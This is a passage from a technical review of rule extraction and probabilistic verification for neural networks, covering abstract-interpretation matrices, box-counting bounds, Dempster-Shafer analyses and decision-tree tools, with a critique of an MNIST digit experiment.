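| k-means (4 clusters) | centroids and probabilities | one point per cluster | spread within clusters | 0.250 | 0 |
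| One Gaussian, moment matching | mean and covariance | matrix products and Gaussian integrals | shape of the distribution after ReLU | 0.753 | 0.079 |
| Polynomials, radial basis functions | coefficients of a curve | inverting the layer | fails if the layer merges points | – | – |
| Fourier transform | a function of frequency | rescaling and a Hilbert transform | links between neurons, unless stored jointly | 0.500 | 0.125 |

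## Turning the abstract network into if-then rules

Domains made of cells lead most directly to rules, because each cell is already a condition that an input either meets or fails. Zhang and Wiklicky want their analysis to extract features of a network, but they don't explain in either paper how to get from the matrix f# to an if-then rule. The steps below follow from the definitions.

### Reading the matrix

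If the inputs are evenly distributed within each cell, the entry of f# in row i and column j is the confidence of the rule "if the input is in cell j, then the output is in cell i". The rule's coverage is p_j, the probability that an input falls in cell j. Each column contains all the rules that share a condition, and their confidences add up to 1.

For the example network with integer inputs from −3 to 3, there are nine input cells, one for each pair of signs. Combining those that behave alike gives four groups:

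| Signs of x1 and x2 | Cells | Coverage | Confidence of "y > 0" | Confidence of "y = 0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both positive | 1 | 9/49 | 1 | 0 |
| one positive, one zero | 2 | 6/49 | 1 | 0 |
| one positive, one negative | 2 | 18/49 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| neither positive | 4 | 16/49 | 0 | 1 |

The rule "if both inputs are positive, then y > 0" has a confidence of 1 and a coverage of 9/49, while "if the signs are mixed, then y > 0" has a confidence of only 1/3 but twice the coverage.

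Multiplying a rule's coverage by its confidence gives the probability that its condition and conclusion both hold. For mixed signs and a positive output, this is 6/49. Dividing by the total probability of a positive output, 21/49, shows that 2/7 of positive outputs come from inputs with mixed signs. The rule's confidence of 1/3 is instead the proportion of mixed-sign inputs that lead to a positive output. A phrase like "mixed signs are a feature of positive outputs" could refer to either proportion.

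### Merging cells

A list with one rule per cell soon becomes too long to read. Cells with the same conclusion can share a rule, whose coverage is the sum of their coverages. Its confidence is the mean of their confidences, weighted by coverage:

confidence = Σ f#_ij p_j / Σ p_j,

where both sums run over the merged cells j. The numerator is the probability that the input is in one of these cells and the output is in cell i, and the denominator is the probability that the input is in one of them.

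For example, the rule "if x1 > 0, then y > 0" merges three cells, in which x2 is negative, zero or positive. Their confidences are 1/3, 1 and 1, and their coverages are 9/49, 3/49 and 9/49. Weighting the confidences by coverage gives a merged confidence of (3 + 3 + 9)/21, or 5/7. The unweighted mean would be 7/9, which is too high because it gives the small cell with x2 = 0 as much weight as the others.

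Merging makes a rule more dependent on the input distribution. Suppose the distribution changes so that x2 is negative with probability 5/7, zero with probability 1/7, and positive with probability 1/7, while the values within each cell stay evenly distributed. The confidences of the nine original rules don't change, but the confidence of the merged rule "if x1 > 0, then y > 0" falls from 5/7 to 11/21, or about 0.52.

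Conclusions can merge too. A classifier gives only one answer for each input, so the confidence of "the output is 2 or 9" is the sum of the confidences of "the output is 2" and "the output is 9".

### Length, confidence and fidelity

If each cell gets its most likely output as its answer, the fidelity of the resulting rules is

Σ p_j · max_i f#_ij.

No other set of rules based on the same cells can do better. For the example network, this gives 15/49 + 16/49 + 2/3 · 18/49 = 43/49, or 88 percent. Two rules are enough to reach it: "if at least one input is positive and neither is negative, then y > 0; otherwise y = 0". Adding more rules over the same cells can't help, because the remaining errors all come from the mixed-sign cells, where both outcomes occur but the rules can give only one answer.

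Dropping every rule below a confidence threshold is one way to shorten a list. With a threshold of 1, the rules for the example network cover 31/49 of the inputs (63 percent) and are always right. Lowering the threshold to 2/3 adds the rule "if the signs are mixed, then y = 0". The list then covers every input but is right for only 88 percent of them.

A threshold can also control how far merging goes. Suppose the inputs are real numbers, uniformly distributed over [−3, 3]², and the cells are the 36 unit squares. In 15 squares the output is always positive, in 15 it is always zero, and in the six along the diagonal it is positive half the time. Merging squares into larger rectangles gives conditions that are easy to read. The table shows some lists of rules for "y > 0", each followed by "otherwise y = 0". The threshold applies only to the rules for "y > 0".

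| Threshold | Conditions for "y > 0" | Rules before "otherwise" | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 > a and x2 > −a, for a = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 | 5 | 0.917 |
| 0.95 | x1 > −2 and x2 > 1; x1 > 1 and x2 > −2 | 2 | 0.889 |
| 0.875 | x1 > −1 and x2 > −1 | 1 | 0.833 |

The five rules in the first row overlap harmlessly, because they have the same conclusion. If we kept the threshold at 1 but allowed only one rule, the best choice would be "if x1 > 0 and x2 > 0, then y > 0", with a fidelity of 0.75. Accepting a few exceptions therefore makes a short list more faithful overall, because the rule can cover more of the region where the output is positive.

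Clusters lead to a different kind of condition. With k-means, an input belongs to the cluster with the nearest centroid, so each condition consists of up to k − 1 linear inequalities, one for each of the other centroids. For the two clusters in Zhang and Wiklicky's hexagon, the condition is a single readable inequality, x1 + x2 > 3 or its opposite. But for clusters of digit images, each inequality could involve all 784 pixels.

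### Chaining rules through the layers

The matrix of a single layer also yields rules, with hidden neurons in their conditions or conclusions. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" together give "if A, then C", but this inference is unreliable when the confidences are below 1. Multiplying the layers' matrices multiplies the confidences along each path and adds the products. The result is correct only if, once the hidden cell is known, the output no longer depends on the input cell.

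Take the conclusion "y > 6" for the example network with integer inputs. Three of the six values in the positive hidden cell (4, 5 and 6) give an output above 6, so the second layer's rule is "if the hidden neurons are positive, then y > 6", with a confidence of 1/2. Chaining it to the first layer's rules gives the right-hand column:

| Condition | Exact confidence of "y > 6" | Chained |
|---|---|---|
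| both inputs positive | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| one positive, one zero | 0 | 1/2 |
| one positive, one negative | 0 | 1/6 |

With mixed signs, the sum of the inputs is at most 3 − 1 = 2, so the output is at most 4. The chained rule still assigns a probability of 1/6 to an impossible outcome. The individual rules can be wrong in either direction, so their errors can cancel out in the overall probability, as they did with the clusters.

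The shortcut of running only one point per cell puts a single 1 in each column, so every rule about a single cell appears to hold either always or never. Only merged rules can have confidences in between, which depend on how many of the representative points agree. For the 36 squares, the centres give "if x1 > 0, then y > 0" a confidence of 2/3, although the true value is 3/4.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

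Zhang and Wiklicky tried their method on one trained network, a classifier for handwritten digits. The images come from a version of the standard MNIST collection on the competition site Kaggle. This version has about 40,000 greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

The network has two convolutional layers with 32 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, then two with 64 filters of 3 by 3. After each pair, a pooling layer keeps only the largest value in every 2 by 2 square. Two fully connected layers follow, with 256 neurons and then 10, one for each digit. The 256-neuron layer contains 803,072 of the network's 887,530 parameters. Training ended with a loss of 0.3446 and a metric of 0.8917, which is presumably the share of images the network classified correctly.

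To define the cells, Zhang and Wiklicky cut the image into 16 blocks of 7 by 7 pixels and let each block be entirely dark (0) or entirely bright (255). This reduces the 256^784 possible images to 2^16, or 65,536, combinations of dark and bright blocks. They estimate each cell's probability by assigning every training image to a cell and counting the images in each.

The paper reports that the network is more likely to recognise a bright top-left corner as a feature of the digit 3, and a bright bottom-right corner as a feature of 2 or 9. It gives no confidence, coverage or fidelity figures for these rules and does not compare them with a baseline. Its evaluation section contains no measurements, but it contrasts the method's aims with those of AI2, which can prove that brightening some of a digit's pixels does not change its classification.

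The wording doesn't specify what "more likely" means. With ten digits, a confidence of 0.15 for "3" would be above the average of 0.10, but the rule would be wrong 85 percent of the time. If the network classified many mosaics of all kinds as "3", both bright and dark top-left corners would seem to suggest "3". The finding may instead describe how often the mosaics classified as "3" have a bright corner.

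The condition "the top-left block is bright" merges 32,768 cells, half of the total. The confidence of a rule with this condition could be very different depending on whether every cell counts equally or in proportion to its share of the training images, and the paper doesn't specify which average produced the findings. Conditions about a single block already allow 320 rules (16 blocks, two shades and ten digits), so a few examples don't show how strong the others are.

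The experiment also doesn't seem to test the layer-by-layer method. That would require cells for the hidden layers, and the paper describes none. The first convolutional layer alone outputs 25,088 values, so recording whether each is zero or positive would allow up to 2^25,088 combinations. Zhang and Wiklicky most likely ran the whole network on each mosaic. In that case the method only queries the network with artificial images.

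The network may be a poor example of a digit classifier. *Handwritten digit recognition*, a personal project page from 2017, describes a network with the same layers and number of parameters, plus dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. That network classified 99.5 percent of unseen images correctly in the same Kaggle competition. If 0.8917 is an accuracy, Zhang and Wiklicky's network made about 20 times as many errors, so the rules extracted from it may partly reflect incomplete training.

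### Do bright corners occur?

A mosaic of 16 squares doesn't look like a digit, and MNIST's layout makes the corners especially doubtful. According to *THE MNIST DATABASE*, the collection's website, its makers scaled each digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box, then put the digit's centre of mass at the centre of the 28 by 28 image.

The background of these images has the value 0 and the ink has values up to 255. Zhang and Wiklicky call high values dark in one place and bright in another, but their cells use 255 for "bright", so a bright block is full of ink. More than 40 percent of the mosaics have at least nine bright blocks. That is at least 441 pixels of solid ink, but the whole 20 by 20 box has only 400 pixels.

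Whether a real image has a bright corner depends on which mosaic it is matched to, and the paper gives no rule for matching them. A natural choice is the mosaic with the smallest sum of squared pixel differences from the image. A block then counts as bright if its average value is above 127.5, so at least 25 of its 49 pixels must contain ink.

If the box is in the middle of the image, it has a margin of four pixels on every side. It shares 9 pixels (3 by 3) with each corner block and 21 pixels (3 by 7) with each of the other blocks along the edge, which is too few to make any of these blocks bright. Only the four inner blocks can be bright, so all the images fall into at most 16 of the 65,536 cells.

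Centring by mass can move the box off the middle, which loosens these limits somewhat. If the box moves two pixels up and two to the left, it shares 5 by 5 pixels with the top-left block, but the block is bright only if almost all 25 are at full strength. The box also moves this way only if the digit's centre of mass is below and to the right of the middle of the box, which a solid patch of ink at the top left makes less likely. We can't work out from geometry alone how many such images exist, and Zhang and Wiklicky give no count. Under this matching rule there should be very few, so both of their findings would describe images that the network hardly ever receives.

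A looser matching rule would produce more bright corners. If a single pixel of ink were enough, many digits might qualify. But the mosaic would then show a faint trace of ink as a solid square, so the network's answer for the mosaic would be weak evidence of its answer for the digit. Under the stricter rule, a "1" drawn as a vertical stroke three pixels wide would end up in the same cell as a blank image, because it fills at most 21 pixels of any block.

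### What a fuller experiment would report

Most of the missing figures would be easy to get. One could run the network once on all the real images and record the cell and predicted digit for each, which would give every rule's coverage and its confidence on real inputs. Comparing that confidence with the confidence computed from the mosaics would show how much the even spread, or the single representative image, distorts the result. The confidence of "3" when the corner is dark would serve as a baseline.

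Fidelity must be measured on images that were not used to build the rules. There are fewer training images than cells, so at least 25,000 cells must be empty, and many others may contain only one image. A rule for a cell with one image has a confidence of 1 on the training data, whatever the network does with the next image in that cell. On the held-out images, one could compare the rules with always giving the network's most common answer, and with a decision tree trained on the network's answers using the same 16 blocks. If even the best possible answer for each cell gave low fidelity, the blocks would be too coarse, and merging them could not help.

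Repeating the analysis on several networks, including one with about 99.5 percent accuracy, would show whether a rule reflects what digit classifiers generally learn or an accident of one training run.

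## Guaranteed bounds on the probability that a rule holds

A confidence computed with the pseudo-inverse can be too high or too low, and the method does not limit the error. A separate line of research, also called probabilistic abstract interpretation, uses a sound analysis to compute lower and upper bounds that are guaranteed to enclose the true probability, although the bounds can be far apart.

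### Regions with weights

*Abstract interpretation of probabilistic semantics* (Monniaux, 2000) shows how to build such an analysis on top of any ordinary abstract domain, such as intervals. One of its examples is a photocopier with sensors that can fail. An ordinary analysis can show only that some combination of failures could mislead the machine, but the machine's designer would like an upper bound on the probability that this happens.

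In his theory, an abstract value is a list of regions, each with a weight. It represents every distribution that we can split into parts, one per region, with each part lying entirely in its region and having total probability no greater than that region's weight. The regions may overlap, because a step such as ReLU can send separate regions to the same place.

At each step of the program, the analysis applies the ordinary sound transformer to every region without changing the regions' weights. The sum of the weights of all regions that intersect an event is an upper bound on the event's probability.

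For the example network with real inputs that are uniform on [−3, 3]², we can start with the four quadrants, each with a weight of 1/4. Intervals give an output in (0, 12] for two positive inputs, exactly 0 for two negative inputs, and [0, 6] for each of the two quadrants with mixed signs. Three regions contain positive outputs, so the probability of a positive output is at most 3/4. Three regions contain zero, so the probability of a zero output is also at most 3/4. Since a network always produces an output, the two probabilities add up to 1, and a positive output has a probability of at least 1/4. (A program with loops might never finish, so this last step would not work there without a proof that it does.)

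These bounds are wide, but they are the best possible if we know only the probabilities of the quadrants. If the inputs with mixed signs are always (3, −1) or (−1, 3), the output is positive 3/4 of the time. If they are always (1, −3) or (−3, 1), it is positive 1/4 of the time. The pseudo-inverse gives only the even distribution, while Monniaux's list represents every distribution with these quadrant probabilities.

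His regions also don't have to fit a fixed set of cells after each layer, so the analysis never spreads the probability out again. In the network whose layers each subtract 1 and apply ReLU, with integer inputs from 1 to 10, the output is always zero after ten layers, but the layer-by-layer calculation with the pseudo-inverse still gave a positive value a probability of 0.35. A single region [1, 10] with a weight of 1 correctly shrinks to [0, 0] after ten layers. After five layers, however, the region is [0, 5], so the bounds on the probability of a positive value are 0 and 1, while the true probability is 0.5.

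Monniaux tried the method on a short program that adds four random numbers between −1 and 1. He divided the range of each number into ten intervals with a weight of 0.1 each. A sum of four such intervals is 0.8 wide, so many of these sums overlap a narrow range such as 0 to 0.2. Counting the overlapping combinations gives an upper bound of 0.26 on the probability that the total falls in that range, about four times the true probability of 0.066. For a total between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.47 and the true probability is 0.30. With 100 intervals per number, the bound for the range 0 to 0.2 falls to 0.086. Monniaux writes that the method represents the amounts of probability quite exactly but loses precision on their location.

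Finer intervals make the list longer. Dividing each of four numbers into 100 intervals gives 100 million combinations, although in this program many of the sums coincide and can share an entry. In general, the analysis may have to merge regions that are close but not identical, which loosens the bounds.

### Scenarios

Cousot and Monerau gave a more general theory in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2012). They imagine that every random choice is made before the program starts. A complete set of these choices is a scenario. Within a scenario no random choices remain, so the program behaves like an ordinary one. A probabilistic program is therefore a function from scenarios to ordinary behaviours, and the probability of a property is the total probability of the scenarios in which it holds.

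In one example, x is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and y is 0 with probability x/3 and otherwise 1. A third random choice sets z. If y is 1, z is 1 with probability 1/5 and 3 with probability 4/5. If y is 0, z is 2 or 4. There are eight scenarios, and the ones where z is 3 have a total probability of 2/5.

This view separates chance from nondeterminism, where a program might do either of two things and we have no probabilities for them. If we don't know the probabilities of the third choice, we can merge the scenarios that differ only in that choice. Each merged scenario allows both behaviours, and its probability is the sum of the original scenarios' probabilities. Since y is 1 with probability 1/2, the probability that z is 3 now lies between 0 and 1/2. Merging all the scenarios into one, with probability 1, gives classical abstract interpretation.

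The only random element in a trained network is the input, so each input is a scenario. If we merge all the inputs in a box into one scenario, it has the probability of the box, and an ordinary sound analysis can describe its outputs.

Cousot and Monerau point out that the pseudo-inverse theory describes expected behaviour and has to relax the usual notion of soundness. This is easy to miss because both approaches are called probabilistic abstract interpretation. Cousot and Monerau's paper even has the same title as one by Di Pierro and Wiklicky. In their follow-up paper, Zhang and Wiklicky introduce probabilistic abstract interpretation in almost the same words as Cousot and Monerau, although their own method does not guarantee soundness in the usual sense.

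### Counting boxes

For a network, both sound theories lead to the same simple algorithm:

1. Divide the input region into boxes and calculate the probability of each.
2. Run a sound analysis, with intervals or zonotopes for example, on every box.
3. Add up the probabilities of the boxes in which the conclusion certainly holds. This is the lower bound.
4. Add the probabilities of the undecided boxes to get the upper bound.

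The table shows the results for a positive output in the example network, where the true probability is 1/2.

| Boxes | Certainly positive | Undecided | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 16 | 6 | 4 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| 100 | 45 | 10 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 4,950 | 100 | 0.495 to 0.505 |

With n² boxes, the undecided ones are the n boxes along the line x1 + x2 = 0, so the gap between the bounds is 1/n. (Some other boxes touch the line at a corner, but a corner has probability 0.) The lower bound, (n − 1)/(2n), equals the estimate from Zhang and Wiklicky's shortcut, which runs only the centre of each box through the network. Using intervals takes about twice as much computation, but it proves that this number is a lower bound and also gives an upper bound.

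We bound a rule's confidence by counting only the boxes that meet its condition and dividing by their total probability. The rule "if x1 > 0, then y > 0" has a confidence of 3/4. With four boxes, the bounds are 1/2 and 1. With sixteen, they are 5/8 and 7/8.

Even wide bounds can show that an estimate is wrong. For the probability of an output above 6, sixteen boxes give bounds of 0.0625 and 0.1875. The estimates of 0.25 from the sign cells and 0 from four k-means clusters both lie outside these bounds. The estimate of 0.083 from the centres of 36 squares lies inside them but is also wrong, since the true value is 0.125.

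Lower bounds for separate conclusions can add up to less than the lower bound for the merged conclusion. With four boxes, the lower bound is 1/4 for "y = 0" and 0 for "0 < y ≤ 6", but 3/4 for "y ≤ 6". The merged bound is higher because all the outputs from the two mixed-sign boxes satisfy "y ≤ 6", even though the analysis doesn't show which are zero. It is therefore better to bound a merged rule directly than to add the bounds of its parts.

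Smaller boxes help only if the analysis of each box is precise enough. Suppose the output y = ReLU(h1 − h2) is always zero. Interval analysis cannot decide any box in which the hidden neurons can be positive, however small the box is, so its upper bound on the probability that y > 0 never falls below 1/2. Zonotope analysis leaves only the n boxes on the diagonal undecided, so its upper bound is 1/n.

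The number of inputs is a more severe limit, because dividing the range of each of d inputs into n parts gives n^d boxes. With 100 parts per input, two inputs give 10,000 boxes and five give 10 billion.

### Sets of distributions

Converse and colleagues computed probabilities of this kind for neural networks in 2020. They used symbolic analysis, which turns the network's behaviour into constraints on its inputs, and measured how much of the input space satisfies those constraints.

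All the box counts above assume that we know the input distribution exactly. Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda, in *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, allow a set of possible distributions for each input, such as all the Gaussians whose mean lies between 0 and 1. They describe the set by a list of weighted intervals, called a Dempster-Shafer structure. The weights add up to 1, and each weight can lie anywhere within its interval. The probability of an event is at least the total weight of the intervals that lie inside it and at most the total weight of those that touch it, as in box counting. In one of their lists, four of the six intervals, with a total weight of 0.7, contain only positive numbers, and the other two contain both positive and negative numbers, so the probability of a positive number is between 0.7 and 1.

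The simplest analysis keeps a separate list for each neuron. These lists don't record how the neurons' values depend on each other, so the analysis has to allow for every possible dependence. In the example network, each of the two hidden neurons is positive with probability 1/2. The probability that at least one is positive is 1/2 if they are always positive together, and 1 if they never are. The analysis therefore bounds the probability of a positive output between 1/2 and 1. The true probability is 1/2.

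Zonotopes preserve more of the dependencies between variables than intervals do. For independent inputs, the analysis takes every combination of input intervals, multiplies their weights, and passes a separate zonotope through the network for each combination.

Goubault and colleagues also developed a version of the interval lists that tracks how variables depend on each other. It uses a copula, a function that describes this dependence separately from how each variable is distributed. At every layer, the analysis records which combinations of input intervals lead to which combinations of output intervals. It can handle inputs that depend on each other in a known way.

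The comparison uses a network with inputs x1 in [−2, 2] and x2 in [−1, 1] and hidden neurons ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2). The table shows each method's bounds on the probability that the hidden neurons' outputs sum to at least 2 when the inputs are uniformly distributed. This happens exactly when x1 is at least 1, so the true probability is 0.25.

| Intervals per input | Separate lists | Lists linked by a copula | Zonotopes |
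|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.05 to 0.52 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.25 to 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 to 0.502 | 0.248 to 0.252 | 0.25 to 0.251 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 intervals hardly improves the separate lists, because most of the remaining gap comes from the missing links. The copula version comes close to the zonotopes here, but its intervals loosen with every layer and it takes more computation. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) extends the idea to inputs whose dependence is only partly known. It proves that the bounds are sound but leaves implementation and testing to future work.

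### Bounds for trained networks

The largest networks that Goubault and colleagues tested are for aircraft collision avoidance and have five inputs and 300 neurons. They bounded the probability that a network gives "clear of conflict" the highest of its five scores, which would break a safety rule. The inputs followed independent Gaussian distributions within fixed ranges. They chose the number of intervals for each input by hand (5, 80, 50, 6 and 5), which gives 600,000 combinations.

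In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a program to choose the boxes. The program always picks the undecided box with the highest probability, samples points in it, favouring those whose outputs barely satisfy or barely break the rule, and fits a small decision tree to them. The tree splits the box into smaller ones, and the program checks each with CROWN, an earlier method related to the verifier that won the 2026 competition. As in PREMAP, the samples affect only where the boxes are cut, so the bounds remain sound.

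The table shows the probability of breaking the rule for five of the nine networks that both groups tested. The last column comes from ProbStar, an older tool that tracks which combinations of neurons are on and off.

| Network | Fixed boxes, zonotopes | Adaptive boxes, CROWN | ProbStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0 to 0.020 | 0 to 0.015 | 0.00002 |
| 2-2 | 0.004 to 0.081 | 0.008 to 0.076 | 0.035 |
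| 3-1 | 0.017 to 0.088 | 0.028 to 0.077 | 0.045 |
| 3-7 | 0.0001 to 0.136 | 0.0001 to 0.076 | 0.004 |
| 5-3 | 0 to 0.039 | 0 to 0.027 | 0.000000002 |

Across the nine networks, the fixed boxes took 40 to 52 seconds, the adaptive ones 47 to 386 seconds on a graphics processor, and ProbStar 7 to 87 minutes. Li and colleagues tuned their settings on network 1-6, which also has their narrowest bounds, so that row may be better than results on other networks would be. Adaptive cuts still clearly help, since a simpler program that always halves a box's longest side, also with CROWN, didn't finish within two hours on any of the nine.

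Both sets of bounds show that these networks rarely break the rule, but not how rarely. For network 1-6, the upper bound of 0.015 is about 800 times ProbStar's figure, though that figure lacks the same guarantee. For another property, on network 1-7, ProbStar gave bounds of 0.9801 and 0.9804 in its faster setting and a value of 0.9769 in its slower one, which can't both be right. The zonotope analysis proved in a quarter of a second that the probability is 1.

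A second test uses ordinary if-then rules for landing a rocket. If the rocket leans 6 to 20 degrees to one side and is turning further that way, the network should steer against it. The networks have nine inputs and 100 hidden neurons. Goubault and colleagues used about 1.8 million boxes to prove that two networks follow two such rules with confidences of at least 0.966, 0.980, 0.986 and 0.999, in 69 to 84 seconds each. On the same networks and rules, Li and colleagues report gaps between 0.08 and 0.65. They stopped dividing boxes once the probability of a box fell below 0.001, so this comparison is weak evidence of which method is better. They acknowledge that their method still performs poorly with many inputs in the worst case.

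### Cutting along the network's own boundaries

Boxes fit a slanted boundary badly, but a single cut along x1 + x2 = 0 would be enough for the example network. *BaB-prob* (2025) makes such cuts by splitting the problem according to whether a chosen neuron's weighted sum is positive or negative. The resulting pieces have slanted sides, so their probabilities are harder to calculate than those of boxes.

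Kofnov and colleagues divide the input space along all the boundaries, so that the network is linear on each of the resulting polytopes. For a given threshold t, they find the part of each polytope where the output is at most t and divide it into simplices (triangles, in two dimensions). They then integrate the input density over the simplices, which gives an exact result for piecewise polynomial densities. In the example network, the inputs with an output above 6 form the triangle with corners (0, 3), (3, 0) and (3, 3). Its area is 4.5 out of 36, so the probability is exactly 1/8, with no undecided region.

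Simple functions bound other densities from above and below, and two ReLU networks bound each network with smooth activation functions in the same way. Both approximations produce bounds that converge to the true distribution. The bounds hold for every threshold t, so one calculation covers all rules of the form "then y > t". The guarantee assumes that the inputs stay within a fixed range.

The difficulty is that the number of polytopes can grow as the width of the widest layer raised to the product of the number of inputs and the number of layers. For three layers and a width of 32, that is about 33,000 polytopes with one input and 35 trillion with three. The experiments were therefore small. One network had layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons and predicted the progress of diabetes, with noise in one input at a time. The average distance between its bounds was 0.013. Other networks classified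 irises and wines with one to three uncertain inputs, with average distances from 0.00008 to 0.076. The bounds were often tight enough to exclude estimates from 100 million random samples.

TU Wien Informatics' announcement, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2025), presents the method as a way to rule out some errors with complete certainty. In it, Daniel Kapla, one of the developers, says that a system like ChatGPT is "much too complex for this method".

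## Other methods that extract rules and measure how often they hold

Guaranteed bounds are practical only for small networks or a few uncertain inputs. For larger networks, researchers usually run the network on many examples and count how often the rule holds. If 1,000 randomly chosen inputs meet a rule's condition, the measured confidence has a standard error of at most 0.016, however large the network is. A method that calculates confidences from the weights therefore has to provide something that counting doesn't, such as a guarantee or the probability of an event too rare to appear in a sample.

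### Exact probabilities in threshold networks

Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, calculate exact confidences for a restricted kind of network with inputs of 0 or 1 and whole-number weights and thresholds. Each neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches its threshold and 0 otherwise.

Some neurons of this kind are equivalent to a short logical rule. To find it, the algorithm goes through the inputs from the largest weight to the smallest. If an input's weight reaches the threshold alone, the rule begins "this input is 1, or …". If the other weights sum to less than the threshold, it begins "this input is 1, and …". For weights of 5, 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 10, the result is "x1 and x2 and at least one of x3 to x6". When neither case applies, the algorithm looks for a rule of the form "at least k of the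 inputs are 1". If that also fails, it splits the problem on the value of one input, and the rule can become exponentially long.

Liu and colleagues therefore also extract probabilistic rules, such as "if x1 = 1, then the output is 1 with probability 0.75". They assume that the inputs are independent. Let p_i be the probability that input i is 1, w_i its weight, and T(i, s) the probability that inputs i to n together contribute at least s to the sum. Then

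T(i, s) = p_i · T(i + 1, s − w_i) + (1 − p_i) · T(i + 1, s).

A program can fill in a table of these values by starting with the last input and working backwards. For n inputs and a threshold θ, the table needs at most nθ entries, whereas trying every combination of input values would take 2^n runs. Fixing x1 at 1 gives the confidence of a rule with the condition "x1 = 1".

For a hidden layer, the table tracks one sum per neuron, so it contains the probability that several neurons are on together. The program then passes every on-off combination of the first hidden layer through the rest of the network. In probabilistic abstract interpretation terms, each hidden cell contains a single combination of values, so abstracting the layers separately causes no error.

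If each hidden layer has a fixed number of neurons, the algorithm runs in pseudo-polynomial time: its running time grows polynomially with the values of the thresholds, which can be exponentially larger than the number of digits needed to write them. Suppose there are 20 binary inputs and every threshold is 100. With two hidden neurons, the table has 20 · 100², or 200,000, entries, compared with about a million possible input combinations. With three, it has 20 million entries, so trying every combination would be quicker.

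Faster algorithms are unlikely to remove this obstacle, because even deciding whether the output can ever be 1 is NP-hard with two hidden neurons. Suppose one neuron turns on when a sum of selected whole numbers is at least b, the other turns on when the sum is at least b + 1, and the output is 1 when exactly one of them is on. The output is then 1 only when the selected numbers add up to exactly b, and deciding whether any selection does so is NP-hard.

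In one test, Liu and colleagues trained a network with ten inputs and two hidden neurons to output 1 if at least five inputs are 1. They trained it with sigmoid neurons, then converted these to threshold neurons. For inputs with x1 = 1, the algorithm gave a 0.7461 probability that the output is 1, which matches the exact value for the function. Estimates from 100 random inputs had a standard deviation of 0.045. But the network has only 1,024 possible inputs, so they could have tested every one.

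The advantage is clearer for rare events. One network outputs 1 only if all 20 of its inputs are 1. The algorithm found the correct probability of that output, about one in a million, whereas 10,000 random inputs never produced it.

Liu and colleagues also trained a network with three hidden neurons on the voting records of 232 members of Congress. The algorithm identified a vote against freezing physicians' fees as by far the strongest sign of a Democrat, and this condition alone classifies 96.9 percent of the records correctly. Votes in Congress are far from independent, so the calculated confidences may not match the frequencies in the records. They leave the size of this error as an open problem.

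### Replacing the network with tables of counts

Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021), in *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, instead estimate the probabilities from data. They turn a neural network and a dataset into a Bayesian network, which is a graph where each node has a table. The table lists the probabilities of the node's values for each combination of values of the nodes that lead to it. The construction has four steps:

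1. Run the dataset through the neural network and record the weighted sums in each layer.
2. Use a standard statistical technique, such as principal component analysis, to reduce each layer to a few linear combinations of its neurons. These are the hidden features.
3. Cut the range of each feature into intervals, which can have equal widths, contain equal numbers of examples or follow gaps in the data.
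4. Make each feature a node, connect it to all the features of the previous layer, and estimate its table from the dataset.

Each entry is the confidence of a rule of the form "if this layer's features lie in these intervals, then that feature of the next layer lies in this one". Berthier and colleagues illustrate the method with a digit classifier that has 227,688 parameters and about 98 percent validation accuracy. In one example, six features with two intervals each represent the whole network, and two of the six replace the 5,408 outputs of a convolutional layer.

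The tables resemble the matrix f#, but they use frequencies from the data instead of the even spread, which removes the error the even spread causes. Principal component analysis would also merge the example network's two identical hidden neurons into one feature, so the impossible outcome "h1 positive, h2 zero" could not arise.

Chaining the tables can still cause errors, as it does with f#. The graph also has no links within a layer, so it treats the features of the first layer as independent, and the features of each later layer as independent given the previous layer's intervals.

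Berthier and colleagues call their abstraction sound, meaning only that every input in the dataset has a positive probability in the Bayesian network. This property suits one of their main applications, a monitor that flags an input as an outlier if its probability is zero. Soundness in this sense doesn't guarantee that a rule holds for inputs outside the dataset.

### Decision trees over neurons

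*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that searches a single layer for rules, using a method that dates from 2019. The user supplies a trained network, a dataset and a property of the output, such as "the answer is 5". The tool runs the network on every example and records either the values of the layer's neurons or only whether each one is on or off. It labels each example according to the property, then trains a decision tree to predict the labels from the neurons. Each path through the tree that ends in examples that all have the same label becomes a rule, with one condition for each branch along the path.

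The tool then tests the rules on separate data and reports each rule's precision, which is its confidence on that data, and its recall, which is the share of examples with the rule's label that meet its condition. The table shows three rules from a small digit classifier whose last two layers have 32 and 10 neurons. Coverage refers to the 60,000 training images, on which every rule has a precision of 100 percent because the tool keeps only paths without exceptions.

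| Label | Conditions | Coverage | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correctly classified as 2 | 15 on-off states in the 32-neuron layer | 1.5% | 94.7% | 18.4% |
| correctly classified as 5 | 12 limits on the ten output scores | 7.2% | 100% | 78.2% |
| wrongly classified | 7 limits on values in the 32-neuron layer | 0.09% | 80% | 30% |

An image that the network mistakes for a 2 counts as an exception to the rule in the first row, even though the network's answer is 2. The rule's confidence may therefore be higher than 94.7 percent if its conclusion is changed to "then the network answers 2." The rule for the 5 had no exceptions in the test, but it may still have some. If the test set had the usual 10,000 images, roughly 700 of them met the rule's condition. With no exceptions among 700 images, we can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate of exceptions is below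 about 0.4 percent.

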